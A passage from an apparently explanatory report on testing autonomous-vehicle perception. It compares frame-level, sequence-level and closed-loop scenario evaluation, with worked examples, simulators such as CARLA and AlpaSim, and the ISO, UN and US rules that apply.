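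They then altered one detector's output to see how the scores would change. Suppressing the first five detections of every object lowered mean average precision only from 0.64 to 0.63, but raised the average delay from 9.0 to 13.8 frames. Increasing the confidence of detections that came at least 20 frames after an object appeared raised mean average precision to 0.70 but left the delay almost unchanged, at 8.9 frames.

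The same conflict occurred with a real design. Combining image features from several frames raised mean average precision from 0.642 to 0.675, but the average delay grew from 9.0 to 10.2 frames because confidence built up gradually after an object appeared. A developer who looked only at mean average precision would have chosen the detector with the longer delay.

### Accuracy that includes computing time

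Average delay counts video frames and ignores how long the detector takes to process each one. *Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) includes this time by comparing the latest output the system has finished at each frame time with where the objects are at that moment. If a detector needs 200 milliseconds to process a frame, its boxes are at least 200 milliseconds out of date when they arrive, and the score falls unless the system predicts how the objects have moved.

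Li and colleagues labelled urban driving videos at 30 frames a second and tested detectors on 24 of the videos. Average precision here is on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Set-up | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Accurate detector (700 ms per frame), computing time ignored | 38.0 |
| The same detector, computing time included | 6.2 |
| Fast detector (31 ms) | 6.0 |
| Best single detector (57 ms) | 12.0 |
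| Best detector with improved scheduling | 13.0 |
| Detector with scheduling, tracking and motion forecasts | 17.8 |
| The same approach with unlimited graphics processors | 20.3 |

The accurate detector lost more than four fifths of its score, but the fast one did no better because it was too inaccurate. Forecasting recovered part of the loss.

The improved scheduling sometimes makes the processor wait. Suppose a detector needs 1.6 frame intervals and has just finished frame 0, at time 1.6. If it starts on frame 1 at once, it finishes at 3.2, and the tester first uses the result at time 4, when it is three frames old. If the detector waits for frame 2 instead, it finishes at 3.6, and the result is only two frames old when the tester first uses it at time 4.

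The size of these losses depends on the hardware, a consumer graphics card that was already a few years old in 2020. The scoring method has lasted better:

- *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022) simplified the task for detectors that finish before the next frame arrives. They only need to predict the next frame.
- *DaDe* (2022) pointed out that this shortcut can fail when processing overruns, because such a detector cannot predict any further ahead.
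- *Context-Aware Streaming Perception in Dynamic Environments* (2022) confirmed that the method also works for tracking, and showed that the surroundings affect the balance between speed and accuracy.
- *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2025) extended it from boxes in the image to three-dimensional positions, which a planner needs. Its benchmark uses nuScenes camera data, allows the delay to vary at random and queries the system at several future moments.

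### Stability of boxes and confidence

A detector can find a car in every frame and still mislead the planner if the car's bounding box jumps between frames. *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a shaking box around a stationary car led the system to predict that the car was about to merge into traffic.

Their Stability Index compares the detector's errors on the same object in two consecutive frames:

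stability = confidence stability × (position + size + heading stability) / 3

Each term runs from 0 to 1. The three box terms measure overlap between the two predicted boxes, after the tester has corrected for the object's real movement. Confidence stability is 1 minus the ratio of the change in confidence to the detector's usual range of scores. For example, if confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and the usual range is 0.9, confidence stability is 0.67. With box terms of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, the index is 0.67 × 0.9, or 0.6.

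On the Waymo Open Dataset, a public set of driving recordings, Wang and colleagues found no evident correlation between the index and either mean average precision or a standard tracking score. Common ways of improving accuracy, such as feeding the detector several frames at once, improved stability only slightly. Training one detector, CenterPoint, to make consistent errors on the same object raised its index for vehicles from 80.5 to 86.0 out of 100.

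The index does not measure accuracy. A box that is always one metre too far to the left is perfectly stable, so testers also need an accuracy score. The final figure is an average over all pairs of frames, so one large jump can have little effect on it when thousands of other pairs are steady.

### What tracking scores average away

Tracking scores already measure how well a system follows objects over time. An older score, MOTA (multiple object tracking accuracy), adds up missed detections, false detections and identity switches, in which the tracker gives the same object a new number. It divides this total by the number of labelled objects, summed over all frames, and subtracts the result from 1.

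*HOTA* (2020) introduced a score that gives detection and identity equal importance. *In Pursuit of Many* (2022) states the formula, for one overlap threshold, as

HOTA = √( sum of A over all true detections / (true + missed + false detections) )

For each true detection, A measures how consistently the tracker kept that object's identity. Without false detections or mix-ups between objects, A is the share of the object's frames in which the tracker gave it the same ID. The final score averages the result over 19 overlap thresholds.

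Consider one object in view for 100 frames, with 10 misses, no false detections and otherwise perfect boxes:

| Pattern of misses | MOTA | HOTA |
|---|---|---|
| 10 separate frames, same identity throughout | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| One 10-frame gap, same identity afterwards | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| One 10-frame gap in the middle, new identity afterwards | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| One 10-frame gap with 5 frames left, new identity afterwards | 0.89 | 0.85 |

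Neither score distinguishes scattered misses from a long gap if the tracker keeps the same identity. HOTA can drop sharply when a gap splits the track in two, but the size of the drop depends mostly on where the split occurs. A single missed frame in the middle would give 0.70 if the tracker assigned a new identity afterwards, not much better than the 0.64 for ten missed frames. A gap near the end of a track, just before a collision, would lower HOTA only slightly.

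MOTA and HOTA also don't measure how dangerous an error is. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* was still making this criticism in March 2026, and proposed effort-based metrics to address it.

### A requirement in spatio-temporal perception logic

A tester can state what must hold in every sequence and look for violations instead of computing an average. Hekmatnejad and colleagues developed spatio-temporal perception logic, a formal language for statements about objects, their positions and classes, and the order of events, for this purpose. One of their requirements is that an object keep its class until it disappears. If that proves too strict, they suggest requiring correct classification in at least four out of five frames.

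They give the relaxed version only in words. For a cyclist, one way to write it in their language is

□ ∀Id1@x. ( C(Id1) = cyclist → ¬◇( F − x ≤ 4 ∧ bad ∧ ◯◇( F − x ≤ 4 ∧ bad ) ) )

where bad = ¬∃Id2. ( Id2 = Id1 ∧ C(Id2) = cyclist )

The symbol □ means "in every frame", ◇ "in this frame or a later one" and ◯ "in the next frame". C is the reported class, F is the current frame number, and x stores the frame number at which the check began. The formula requires that whenever the system reports an object as a cyclist, it does so in at least four of the five frames starting there. This assumes that the system's first label is right; a tester with human-made labels could use the true class instead.

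Hekmatnejad and colleagues provide a short sequence from KITTI, a public driving dataset, with a detector's output at 25 frames a second. Object 2 is a cyclist.

| Frame | Reported class of object 2 | Width of box (pixels) | Bad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cyclist | 211 | no |
| 1 | cyclist | 206 | no |
| 2 | pedestrian | 213 | yes |
| 3 | cyclist | 212 | no |
| 4 | pedestrian | 107 | yes |
| 5 | cyclist | 189 | no |

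The check that starts at frame 0 covers frames 0 to 4, two of which are bad, so the sequence violates the requirement. The check that starts at frame 1 fails for the same reason.

The box widths suggest that the two errors differ. In frame 2 the box is as wide as before, so the detector probably found the cyclist but chose the wrong class. In frame 4 the box is half as wide and almost coincides with a separate pedestrian's box in frame 3, so the identity numbers were probably mixed up and the cyclist is missing. The requirement fails either way, because a frame with a missing cyclist also counts as bad.

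A rule over five frames is much stricter than a required recall of 0.8, which would permit a gap of any length in a long enough recording, but the rule is not a good test for long gaps. If "bad" means missed, the detector with independent misses in the earlier example breaks the rule in 8% of five-frame windows (1 − 0.9⁵ − 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴), and the detector with long gaps breaks it in 12%. These figures are close, although only the second detector is ever likely to lose the pedestrian for 14 frames. A tester worried about long gaps should write a rule that forbids them directly.

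Some rules need no human-made labels, and some can be used to check those labels. One of Hekmatnejad and colleagues' rules requires that if an object suddenly vanishes away from the edge of the image, it is hidden behind another object. When applied to the human-made labels in KITTI's tracking benchmark, this rule exposed inconsistent "largely occluded" labels in 17 of 21 sequences. The main practical weakness is that many rules rely on correct identity numbers, which can also be wrong.

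### The distance at which detection stays reliable

A sequence of frames recorded as a vehicle approaches an object also shows how detection changes with distance. *Perception Characteristics Distance* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector following a car on a motorway. Its confidence stays above 0.9 at close range, but beyond about 70 metres it fluctuates and briefly drops to 0.24. With a fixed threshold of 0.4, the car would intermittently disappear from the object list.

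Their measure is the greatest distance at which a detection is good enough with sufficient probability. They score each detection by multiplying its confidence by its overlap with the true box, fit a curve to the mean score over distance, and estimate the spread of scores separately for each range of distances. Suppose the mean is 0.6 at 80 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If scores follow a normal distribution, the chance of exceeding 0.5 is 69%. If the mean falls to 0.45 at 100 metres and the standard deviation stays the same, the chance is 40%. A tester who requires a chance above 50% would therefore put the limit between 80 and 100 metres. The summary figure averages such distances over many pairs of score and probability thresholds.

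Jiang and colleagues drove a test vehicle towards a red car and a dummy pedestrian on a closed road in Virginia. They recorded 1,231 images at distances from 4 to 250 metres, in clear daylight and in artificial rain by day, at night and at night under streetlights. The paper reports the rain rate inconsistently, as 64 mm an hour in one place and as 20 and 40 in another. They tested five detection models and five segmentation models, which outline objects pixel by pixel, without training them further on these scenes.

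In 11 of 16 experiments, the models that did well on the new measure also did well on the standard scores. The measures disagreed most clearly on the car on a rainy night. DyHead had the higher average precision at an overlap of 0.5 (0.36 against GLIP's 0.29), but its average reliable distance was only 22 metres, against GLIP's 37. GLIP's scores varied less, and at long range it missed the car entirely over a shorter stretch. Jiang and colleagues also present a disagreement over the pedestrian in daylight, but the two distances, 23.5 and 23.4 metres, are too close to mean much.

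A distance in metres is easier to compare with a stopping distance than average precision is. However, the measure does not show whether failures cluster, because the statistical model treats the deviations in successive images as independent. Scattered failures and a long run of consecutive failures at the same range could therefore give similar results. Taking the greatest distance that meets the requirement could also hide shorter distances that do not.

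### Latency and dropped frames

A gap can also arise when the detector never processes a frame. If frames arrive faster than the detector can handle them, a real-time system keeps the newest and discards the rest. Pham and colleagues measured this in two driving systems, Apollo and Autoware. They replayed nuScenes recordings to Apollo at 20 frames a second, a harsh test because its default rate is 10. Apollo's lidar detector took 116 milliseconds per frame on average in a ten-scene sample, so it could process only 8.6 frames a second, and it dropped 52.7% of the frames. Autoware, running on simulated sensor data, took 128 milliseconds on average and dropped 6.8%.

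Processing time rose with the number of detected objects, by about 0.8 milliseconds per object in Apollo. The system is therefore most likely to drop frames in crowded scenes. Pham and colleagues' tool ADPerf exploits this by editing recorded lidar data. It adds stray points beside objects, inserts copies of objects about three metres from the originals, or moves objects closer together. It then measures processing time, estimates which frames a live system would drop, and checks how losing them changes the predicted paths of other road users.

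The two tested detectors had different weaknesses. Extra objects slowed CenterPoint, the type of detector in Autoware, by 11.5 milliseconds on average and raised its share of dropped frames to 16.25%. PointPillars, the type in Apollo, was almost unaffected by extra objects but more sensitive to stray points, which slowed it by up to 6.2 milliseconds.

The effect on predicted paths was small. Stray points had the largest effect, increasing the average deviation by up to 0.24 metres and the deviation at the end of the path by up to 0.34 metres. Pham and colleagues attribute the small effect partly to the system never losing more than two frames in a row. This fits the case for sequence-level testing, since a high share of dropped frames had little effect on the predictions when the gaps were short. But only 18.5% of the cars in these scenes were moving, which limited how large the prediction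 errors could be.

In a simulated drive, Autoware had to travel 60 metres and change lanes, which took 30 seconds in the original scenario. Pham and colleagues then added four vehicles to the next lane. The share of frames taking more than 100 milliseconds rose from 13.8% to 23%, and the car stopped and never changed lanes, even when it was safe to do so. They traced the failure to the tracker, which had deleted objects after long gaps. The objects came back without a history, the predicted paths no longer matched the detected positions, and the system kept replanning.

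The explanation is plausible, but the added vehicles changed the traffic as well as the computing load. A drive with the same vehicles and a faster processor would have separated the two effects. Pham and colleagues also do not report how long the gaps in this drive were.

### Recorded sequences and the missing response

The main objection to sequence-level tests, which also applies to frame-level tests, is that the recording does not respond to the system. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics* notes that replanning can compensate for an error in a closed-loop test, while an open-loop test gives no feedback about which errors would have provoked a dangerous response. The lack of feedback affects the length of a detection gap as well as its consequences. If the system missed a pedestrian for whom the recorded driver braked, it would have approached faster, and the pedestrian would have grown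 larger in the image sooner. The detector might then have recovered earlier than it did on the recording, but with less room to stop.

Defenders of sequence-level tests can reply that the recordings keep real sensor data. Low sun can blind a camera for several seconds and a parked van can hide a child for one, so misses in consecutive frames depend on each other. A simulator has to reproduce how long such effects last as well as how they look, while a recording already contains them. Engineers can also use the measured lengths of these gaps in detection to decide what to put into simulated drives.

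The objection is also weaker for the early part of an encounter. Until the system would have steered or braked differently from the recorded driver, the recording shows what the system would have seen. Delay to first detection often falls within this period, provided the system would have approached at a similar speed. After that point, the recording gradually becomes less useful. Replaying a drive could have revealed Autoware's slow frames and deleted tracks, but the car in the recording would have changed lanes regardless.

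## The case for testing the whole vehicle in scenarios

Because a recording does not change in response to the system under test, supporters of system-level testing judge a perception model by how the vehicle drives when using it. They argue that later components can correct an error or make it worse, and that errors can build up or die out as the car moves. Harm also results only from what the vehicle does, so they would rather count collisions, near misses and needless stops than infer them from errors in an object list.

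### How later components change the effect of an error

Research on attacks against detectors offers some of the clearest evidence that later components can absorb errors. *PASS* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that an attack can succeed against the detector up to 98% of the time without affecting the tracker's results. The paper also surveys 23 papers on attacks against camera detection, such as printed patterns that hide an object from the detector, and finds that 20 of them measured only the effect on the detector.

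In a 2020 contest, teams designed a pattern for the side of a truck in a simulated drive. The car had a detector and a tracker, and a team scored only if the car drove into the truck. One pattern fooled the detector more than 60% of the time but failed because the tracker kept the truck on its list. Only the few patterns that hid the truck for many consecutive frames caused collisions.

The contest is good evidence against judging an attack by frame counts, but weaker evidence for testing the whole vehicle. A sequence-level test that counted long detection gaps would probably have identified the successful patterns too.

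Later components can also make an error worse. In Wang and colleagues' example, a shaking bounding box made a stationary car seem about to merge. If the box shifts sideways by 30 centimetres between frames a tenth of a second apart, the car appears to move at 3 m/s, and the planner may brake hard. A frame-level test that accepts centre distances of up to 2 metres would count both detections as correct.

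### How errors build up through feedback

NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026), a competition for driving software, uses closed-loop testing because, according to NVIDIA, a small planning error can change later observations, interactions and risk.

Suppose a system misjudges the direction of the lane by half a degree. At 14 m/s the car drifts sideways by about 12 centimetres a second. In an open-loop test, the next recorded frame puts the car back in the middle of the lane, so the tester sees the same negligible error in every frame. In a closed-loop test, the car is 60 centimetres off centre after five seconds if nothing corrects the drift. The cameras' view from there may be rare in the training data, and the next error may be larger.

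Feedback can also correct an error. If the system detects after one second that the car is off centre, it steers back before the drift becomes dangerous. The open-loop error is half a degree whether the car recovers or leaves the lane, so an open-loop test cannot distinguish the two systems.

### Systems without an object list

An end-to-end system may have no object list for a frame-level or sequence-level test to score. Japan raised related concerns at a UN working group in October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations, Japan's paper described end-to-end systems as black boxes whose decisions are hard to inspect, reproduce and trace to a cause after an accident. Japan proposed that the group consider whether such systems need their own requirements.

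Some end-to-end models produce readable intermediate results. Cho, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding What Shapes the Plan*, built a driving model with 64 internal slots, each of which can yield an object class and a bounding box. A tester could compare these boxes with human labels. But a correct description of the scene does not guarantee a safe plan. Cho and colleagues also examined models that explain their decisions in words, and found plans that led to collisions even though the explanations described the scene correctly. In one example, the same explanation fits two situations that call for different speeds, and using one situation's speed in the other can cause a crash. They took these cases from a set of high-risk situations, so the cases do not show how often such failures would happen in ordinary driving.

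A system-level test can apply the same pass criteria whether or not a system has an object list. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the open-source driver-assistance system openpilot, uses such a test to compare its model with the modular planner UniAD and several other kinds of driving network.

### From a driving domain to a concrete scenario

Scenario-based testing works down from the operational design domain to individual runs, because driving around a simulated town until something happens is not enough to support a safety claim. ISO 34501, an international vocabulary standard, has four levels of scenario. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, an abstract scenario states it in a formal, machine-readable way, a logical scenario gives a range for each parameter, and a concrete scenario fixes every value. The European research project Hi-Drive maps its own terms onto these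 levels. Many engineers leave out the abstract level.

Here is how the steps might look for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van:

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Operational design domain | city streets at up to 50 km/h, in daylight, dry or raining |
| Functional scenario | a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van into the car's path and freezes there |
| Logical scenario | car speed 30–50 km/h; pedestrian comes into view 15–40 m ahead; walking speed 1.5 m/s; dry or heavy rain |
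| Concrete scenario | 50 km/h, 25 m, 1.5 m/s, dry |

In the concrete scenario, the pedestrian has to walk 1.2 metres to reach the car's path, which takes 0.8 seconds. Without braking, the car would arrive about 1.8 seconds after the pedestrian comes into view.

Suppose the sensors deliver ten frames a second, the tracker needs three detections to confirm a new object, and the planner and brakes take another 0.3 seconds. If the detector finds the pedestrian in the first frame, the third detection comes 0.2 seconds later and braking starts at 0.5 seconds. The car travels 7 metres before braking and 16.3 metres while braking at 6 m/s², so it stops 1.7 metres short of the pedestrian.

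### Adding occlusion, glare and rain

The van already creates one perception disturbance, occlusion, by hiding the pedestrian until the last moment. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Chandra Shekar and Arab, 2025) includes a similar scenario, in which a child runs into the road between two vehicles, and lists perception delay among the quantities to measure. Testers can also add rain or a low sun behind the pedestrian. They can simulate these conditions in the sensor data or use a perception error model, which statistically adds realistic errors to the true scene.

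If heavy rain makes the detector miss the pedestrian in the first two frames, braking starts at 0.7 seconds instead of 0.5, and the car hits the pedestrian at 3.7 m/s, or about 13 km/h. The table gives the stopping distance from each speed, including the distance covered before braking.

| Speed when the pedestrian comes into view | Distance needed, dry | Distance needed, heavy rain |
|---|---|---|
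| 30 km/h | 10 m | 12 m |
| 40 km/h | 16 m | 18 m |
| 50 km/h | 23 m | 26 m |

These figures suggest that a cautious planner can compensate for missed detections. If the planner slows to 30 km/h beside parked vans, the car can stop within 12 metres even though the detector missed two frames. If it keeps to 50 km/h, the same two misses cause the car to hit a pedestrian 25 metres ahead. If the pedestrian is 15 metres ahead, a car travelling at 50 km/h would hit them even with no delay, so no improvement to the detector could prevent the collision, but a more cautious planner could.

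Rain can also affect parts of the car that a perception test leaves out. The table assumes that the car can still brake at 6 m/s² on a wet road. At 5 m/s², it would need about 29 metres to stop from 50 km/h, 3 metres more than in the table, even if the detector performed equally well.

### Choosing which values to run

The simplest method is a grid. With five speeds (every 5 km/h), six distances (every 5 metres) and two weather conditions, the pedestrian scenario has 60 concrete versions. If the planner holds the car's speed constant until it reacts to the pedestrian, the car hits the pedestrian in 4 of the 30 dry runs and 6 of the 30 wet ones. Rain changes the outcome in two cases, 45 km/h with 20 metres and 50 km/h with 25 metres.

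A grid grows quickly, though. Adding five walking speeds and four sun positions would raise the 60 runs to 1,200. Chandra Shekar and Arab varied five parameters, with five to nine values each, for a total of 15,120 combinations. They ran a little over 1,000 scenarios and reported complete coverage of the parameter space, but their index only checks that each value of each parameter occurs in at least one test. Nine well-chosen runs would be enough for a perfect score, because no parameter has more than nine values. Chandra Shekar and Arab also report testing 87% of the combinations they had identified as critical, which is more informative but depends on how well they identified them.

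Random sampling avoids the fixed steps of a grid. In *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework*, Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta (2024) first generate abstract scenarios automatically, such as different sequences of lane changes by surrounding cars. They then draw concrete values from ranges that an expert sets or that come from earlier data. For instance, "dusk" becomes an exact time between 16:00 and 22:00. If the values follow their real-world frequencies, the share of failed runs directly estimates how often the system would fail in such encounters, but most runs will be easy.

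A search uses earlier results to choose the next run. At 50 km/h in the dry, the car fails at 15 metres and passes at 40. A tester who keeps halving the interval would try 27.5 metres (pass), 21.3 (fail), 24.4 (pass) and 22.8 (fail). These four runs would place the limit between 22.8 and 24.4 metres. This works only if the outcome changes once along the range. A detector that also missed small, distant pedestrians could fail again further out, and the search would not find those failures.

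With more parameters, a search needs a score that shows how close each run came to failure. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (Liu, 2026) combines time to collision, minimum distance, lane departure, jerk and collisions into one risk score, and prioritizes the scenarios with the highest scores. For pedestrian crossings, Liu varies the crossing position, walking speed, occlusion and car speed. Such a method is good at finding failures, but the share of selected runs that fail is not the failure rate in real driving.

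Importance sampling lets a tester run many dangerous cases and still estimate the real crash rate. The tester runs these cases more often than they occur in real traffic, then gives each one less weight in the estimate. Suppose 1% of real encounters with a pedestrian behind a van are hard ones, at 40 km/h or more and within 25 metres. If the car crashes in half of these and in none of the others, the true crash rate is 0.5%. If the tester makes half of 1,000 runs hard, about 250 end in a crash. Each hard run is weighted by 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, so the estimate is 250 × 0.02 / 1,000, which is again 0.5%.

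In 1,000 runs, plain random sampling would include only about ten hard encounters and about five crashes, and its standard error would be roughly eight times as large. The advantage depends on knowing in advance which cases are hard. Each crash in an encounter the tester had classed as easy would count almost 100 times as much as a crash in a hard one, so a few such crashes could make the estimate very unstable.

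### Choosing a platform

The platform determines how much of the chain from sensor to brake the test includes.

| Platform | What the perception model receives | What a perception error can change |
|---|---|---|
| Log replay | recorded sensor data | the object list and the plan, but not the next frame |
| Simulated sensors | artificial images or lidar points | the simulated car's movement and its next view |
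| Hardware in the loop | simulated data, processed on the car's own computer | the same, with real computing delays |
| Test track | real sensor data, with dummies as road users | the real car's movement |
| Public road | real sensor data | the real car's movement and other people's reactions |

Hu and colleagues chose simulation for their platform because it is cheap, safe and repeatable, whereas a complete automated test car can cost about $250,000. Their main concern was how closely simulation matches reality.

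For the pedestrian scenario, a team might run all 1,200 versions in simulation, repeat those with narrow margins on the car's own computer, and stage a few on a track with a dummy. The second step can change the result because the car's computer may be slower than the simulation assumed. At 50 km/h, an extra 0.08 seconds adds 1.1 metres of travel before the car brakes, which cuts its margin in the dry 25-metre case from 1.7 metres to 0.6.

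### Current closed-loop tools

Bench2Drive, a benchmark that Jia and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University released in 2024, runs in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Its 220 short routes cover 44 situations, such as a pedestrian emerging from behind a parked vehicle, with five routes for each situation in varied weather and places. CARLA generates its images from three-dimensional models, much as a computer game does, so a perception error can change the car's path, what its cameras record next and how the simulated traffic responds. However, because the images are artificial, a simulated pedestrian may be easier or harder for a detector to recognise than a real one.

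NVIDIA's AlpaSim starts from recorded drives instead. *OpenLongTail* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. A neural network reconstructs the recorded scene in three dimensions.
2. At each step, the simulator places virtual cameras at the car's current position and produces the images that they would capture.
3. The driving system processes these images and outputs a plan.
4. The simulator moves the car and uses a separate model of the ground and the map to check for collisions and lane departures.

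A perception error therefore affects the next images in AlpaSim, as it does in CARLA, but AlpaSim's images look much more realistic. Such scenes have also become quick to make. *Instant NuRec* (2026) reports reconstructing 10 to 20 seconds of multi-camera driving in about 1.5 seconds. Cho and colleagues tested their model on 913 AlpaSim scenes.

Other road users do not always react to the test car in a closed-loop simulation. In the tests that *Lao Siji* reports, AlpaSim ran at ten steps a second and the other road users replayed their recorded movements, so the perception model could influence the test car and its camera images but not anyone else's behaviour. If the test car brakes for a pedestrian when the recorded driver did not, a following car that replays its old path will hit it from behind, and the tester has to decide whether to count the collision. A recorded pedestrian who waited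 for the original car will wait at the same moment for the test car, even if it arrives late.

A recorded drive also rarely includes the event the tester wants. For the van scenario, someone would have to insert a pedestrian into the reconstruction or generate new images. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) takes the second approach, using a generative model to produce camera images inside AlpaSim. The paper compares this model with the usual reconstruction while keeping the driving system, traffic, vehicle physics and starting conditions the same, so any systematic difference in the driving must come from the images. This is a sensible check on the tool, but the two image sources could agree with each other and both differ from a real camera.

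Some closed-loop simulators do not test perception. *FlowSim* (2026) predicts the internal features that a driving network would have calculated from images, without generating the images. Each step takes only 0.04 to 0.06 seconds, but the part of the network that turns images into features no longer runs on new images. The test can therefore reveal a bad response to those features but not a failure to recognise a pedestrian in the rain. Developers comparing closed-loop scores need to know which parts of the system were running.

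### Setting pass criteria

The obvious criterion is that the car must not touch the pedestrian. But in some versions of the scenario, no car could stop in time from the starting speed, so a tester may instead limit the impact speed or compare the system with a reference driver. Suppose the reference driver starts braking one second after the pedestrian comes into view, also at 6 m/s². At 50 km/h and 25 metres, this driver would hit the pedestrian at 8 m/s. The automated car stops in time in the dry and hits the pedestrian at 3.7 m/s in heavy rain. It does better than the reference driver in both cases but fails the no-contact criterion in the rain.

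If the test counted only collisions, a car could score well by driving very slowly or stopping for shadows. Liu therefore also measures average speed, the share of the route completed and the smoothness of steering and braking. A useful companion to the pedestrian scenario has the same van but no pedestrian, and the car passes only if it drives by without braking sharply. This test would show whether a developer had reduced missed detections by accepting many more false detections.

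The tester also has to check that the intended scenario happened. Goyal and colleagues use an automatic monitor that checks both whether the car met the safety requirement and whether the run matched the planned scenario. The second check matters in a closed loop because the system's behaviour can change the test conditions. If the pedestrian steps out at a fixed time and the car has been driving more slowly than expected, the pedestrian may appear 60 metres ahead instead of 25. The car will pass the test, but the run will not have tested late detection. Tying the pedestrian's movement to the car's distance usually prevents this.

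### Weighting the results by exposure

In the example grid, 10 of the 60 runs (17%) end in a collision. The grid includes a distance of 15 metres as often as one of 40 metres, so this percentage is not a crash rate. The car crashes in 0.5% of encounters under the real frequencies assumed in the importance sampling example.

To compare this with a safety claim, the tester also needs to know how often such encounters occur. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van and freezes in the car's path once in 1,000 hours of driving, a crash share of 0.5% means five crashes per million hours. This scenario alone would then rule out a claim of fewer than one injury per million hours, unless fewer than one crash in five caused an injury. If the encounter occurs once in 10,000 hours, the same crash share means 0.5 crashes per million hours, which is compatible with the claim.

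Public benchmarks generally don't weight scenarios by how often they occur in real traffic. According to *Lao Siji*, the AlpaSim challenge ranks entries using item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates ability from tasks of differing difficulty. This can rank driving systems more fairly than a plain average, but like mean average precision, it doesn't estimate how many crashes to expect. Exposure weighting requires data on real traffic, and even a good estimate covers only the scenarios that someone thought to include.

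### What the ISO standards ask for

Two international standards from 2022 provide a basis for much of this procedure. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise without a fault in the hardware or software, for instance when a correctly working camera cannot see a pedestrian against the sun. It calls for developers to identify such limitations and the conditions that trigger them, and to test the resulting scenarios. It covers sensing, planning and actuation separately as well as the complete system, but developers set the numerical limits themselves.

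ISO 34502 describes a scenario-based evaluation for automated driving and groups critical scenarios by whether they involve perception, traffic or vehicle control. It covers only limited-access highways, so it excludes a pedestrian behind a parked van on a city street, though a developer could apply the same method there. Bolovinou and co-authors describe a draft ISO standard on generating test scenarios that makes a similar division, with separate scenarios for testing perception, decision-making and control.

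These standards support combining component tests with vehicle tests, but they do not justify ignoring perception scores once the whole vehicle has passed.

### What the regulations ask for

The UN's approach to approving automated vehicles combines audits, simulation, track tests and tests in real traffic, according to the French transport ministry's *Use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (2023). According to Connected Automated Driving, the regulation that the UN vehicle forum adopted in June 2026 keeps this combination and requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as a competent human driver.

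This regulation, UN Regulation 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the participating countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. Connected Automated Driving had expected it to take effect about a month after its July report. A parallel global technical regulation covers countries with other approval systems, including the United States.

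According to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* regulation (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft global regulation, similarly explains that the regulation relies on a safety case instead of a single performance threshold.

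Assessors can still run their own tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of an April 2026 European Commission note, they choose scenarios based on the driving function, its operational design domain and the claims in the manufacturer's safety case. If a manufacturer claimed that its car could handle pedestrians emerging from behind parked vans, an assessor could test that claim, in simulation if the manufacturer's tools are suitable. The details remain unsettled. In September 2026, Britain pointed out that some requirements in the regulation have no matching assessment, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

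The European Union already has binding rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022, last consolidated in March 2026). The regulation also sets parameters for traffic scenarios, so it comes closer than the UN texts to a fixed set of vehicle tests.

The United States has a much more specific vehicle-level rule, although it concerns automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars rather than automated driving. FMVSS 127 requires all new light vehicles to brake automatically for vehicles and pedestrians. In one of its tests, a pedestrian crosses the road from behind an obstruction, much like in the van scenario, and the car passes if it avoids contact. The Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) records a correction to this test. The rule also has tests in which the car must not brake sharply,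 such as when driving over a steel plate, so it covers the consequences of both missed and false detections.

Manufacturers currently have until 1 September 2029 to comply. In November 2026 the US road safety agency NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to 1 September 2031 (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The agency's head explained that the technology had not progressed as much as expected. The brakes must intervene at speeds of up to 90 mph (145 km/h) for vehicles ahead and 45 mph (72 km/h) for pedestrians. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and is taking comments until July 2027.

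None of these rules sets a minimum recall or average precision. An older rule, UN Regulation 157, does set a requirement for the perception system itself. The regulation has covered automated lane keeping on motorways since 2021, and it requires the manufacturer to declare a forward detection range of at least 46 metres, which testers then verify. That is about twice the 23 metres that a car travelling at 60 km/h needs to stop once it is braking at 6 m/s². But a minimum range does not limit how long the system may lose an object after first detecting it.

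## Putting perception errors into a simulated drive

Engineers can also run closed-loop tests without simulating camera images or lidar points. They measure a perception system's errors on real recordings, build a statistical model of those errors, and use it to alter the true object list in a simulator. The planner receives the altered list and drives the simulated car. The method is meant to show how the vehicle responds to errors like those measured in frame-level scoring. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating Perception and Prediction*, proposed a version of it at Uber's self-driving unit because they considered sensor simulation expensive and its output too different from real data.

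### From an error log to a crash count

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the perception system on recorded drives and match its output to labelled objects.
2. Fit a perception error model, which takes a true scene and returns an object list that the system might have produced.
3. In the simulator, pass each true scene through the model and send the result to the planner.
4. Repeat each scenario many times, because the errors are random, and count collisions and near misses.

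Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, write the idea as two equations:

perceived world = true world + error

vehicle's response = planner(true world + error)

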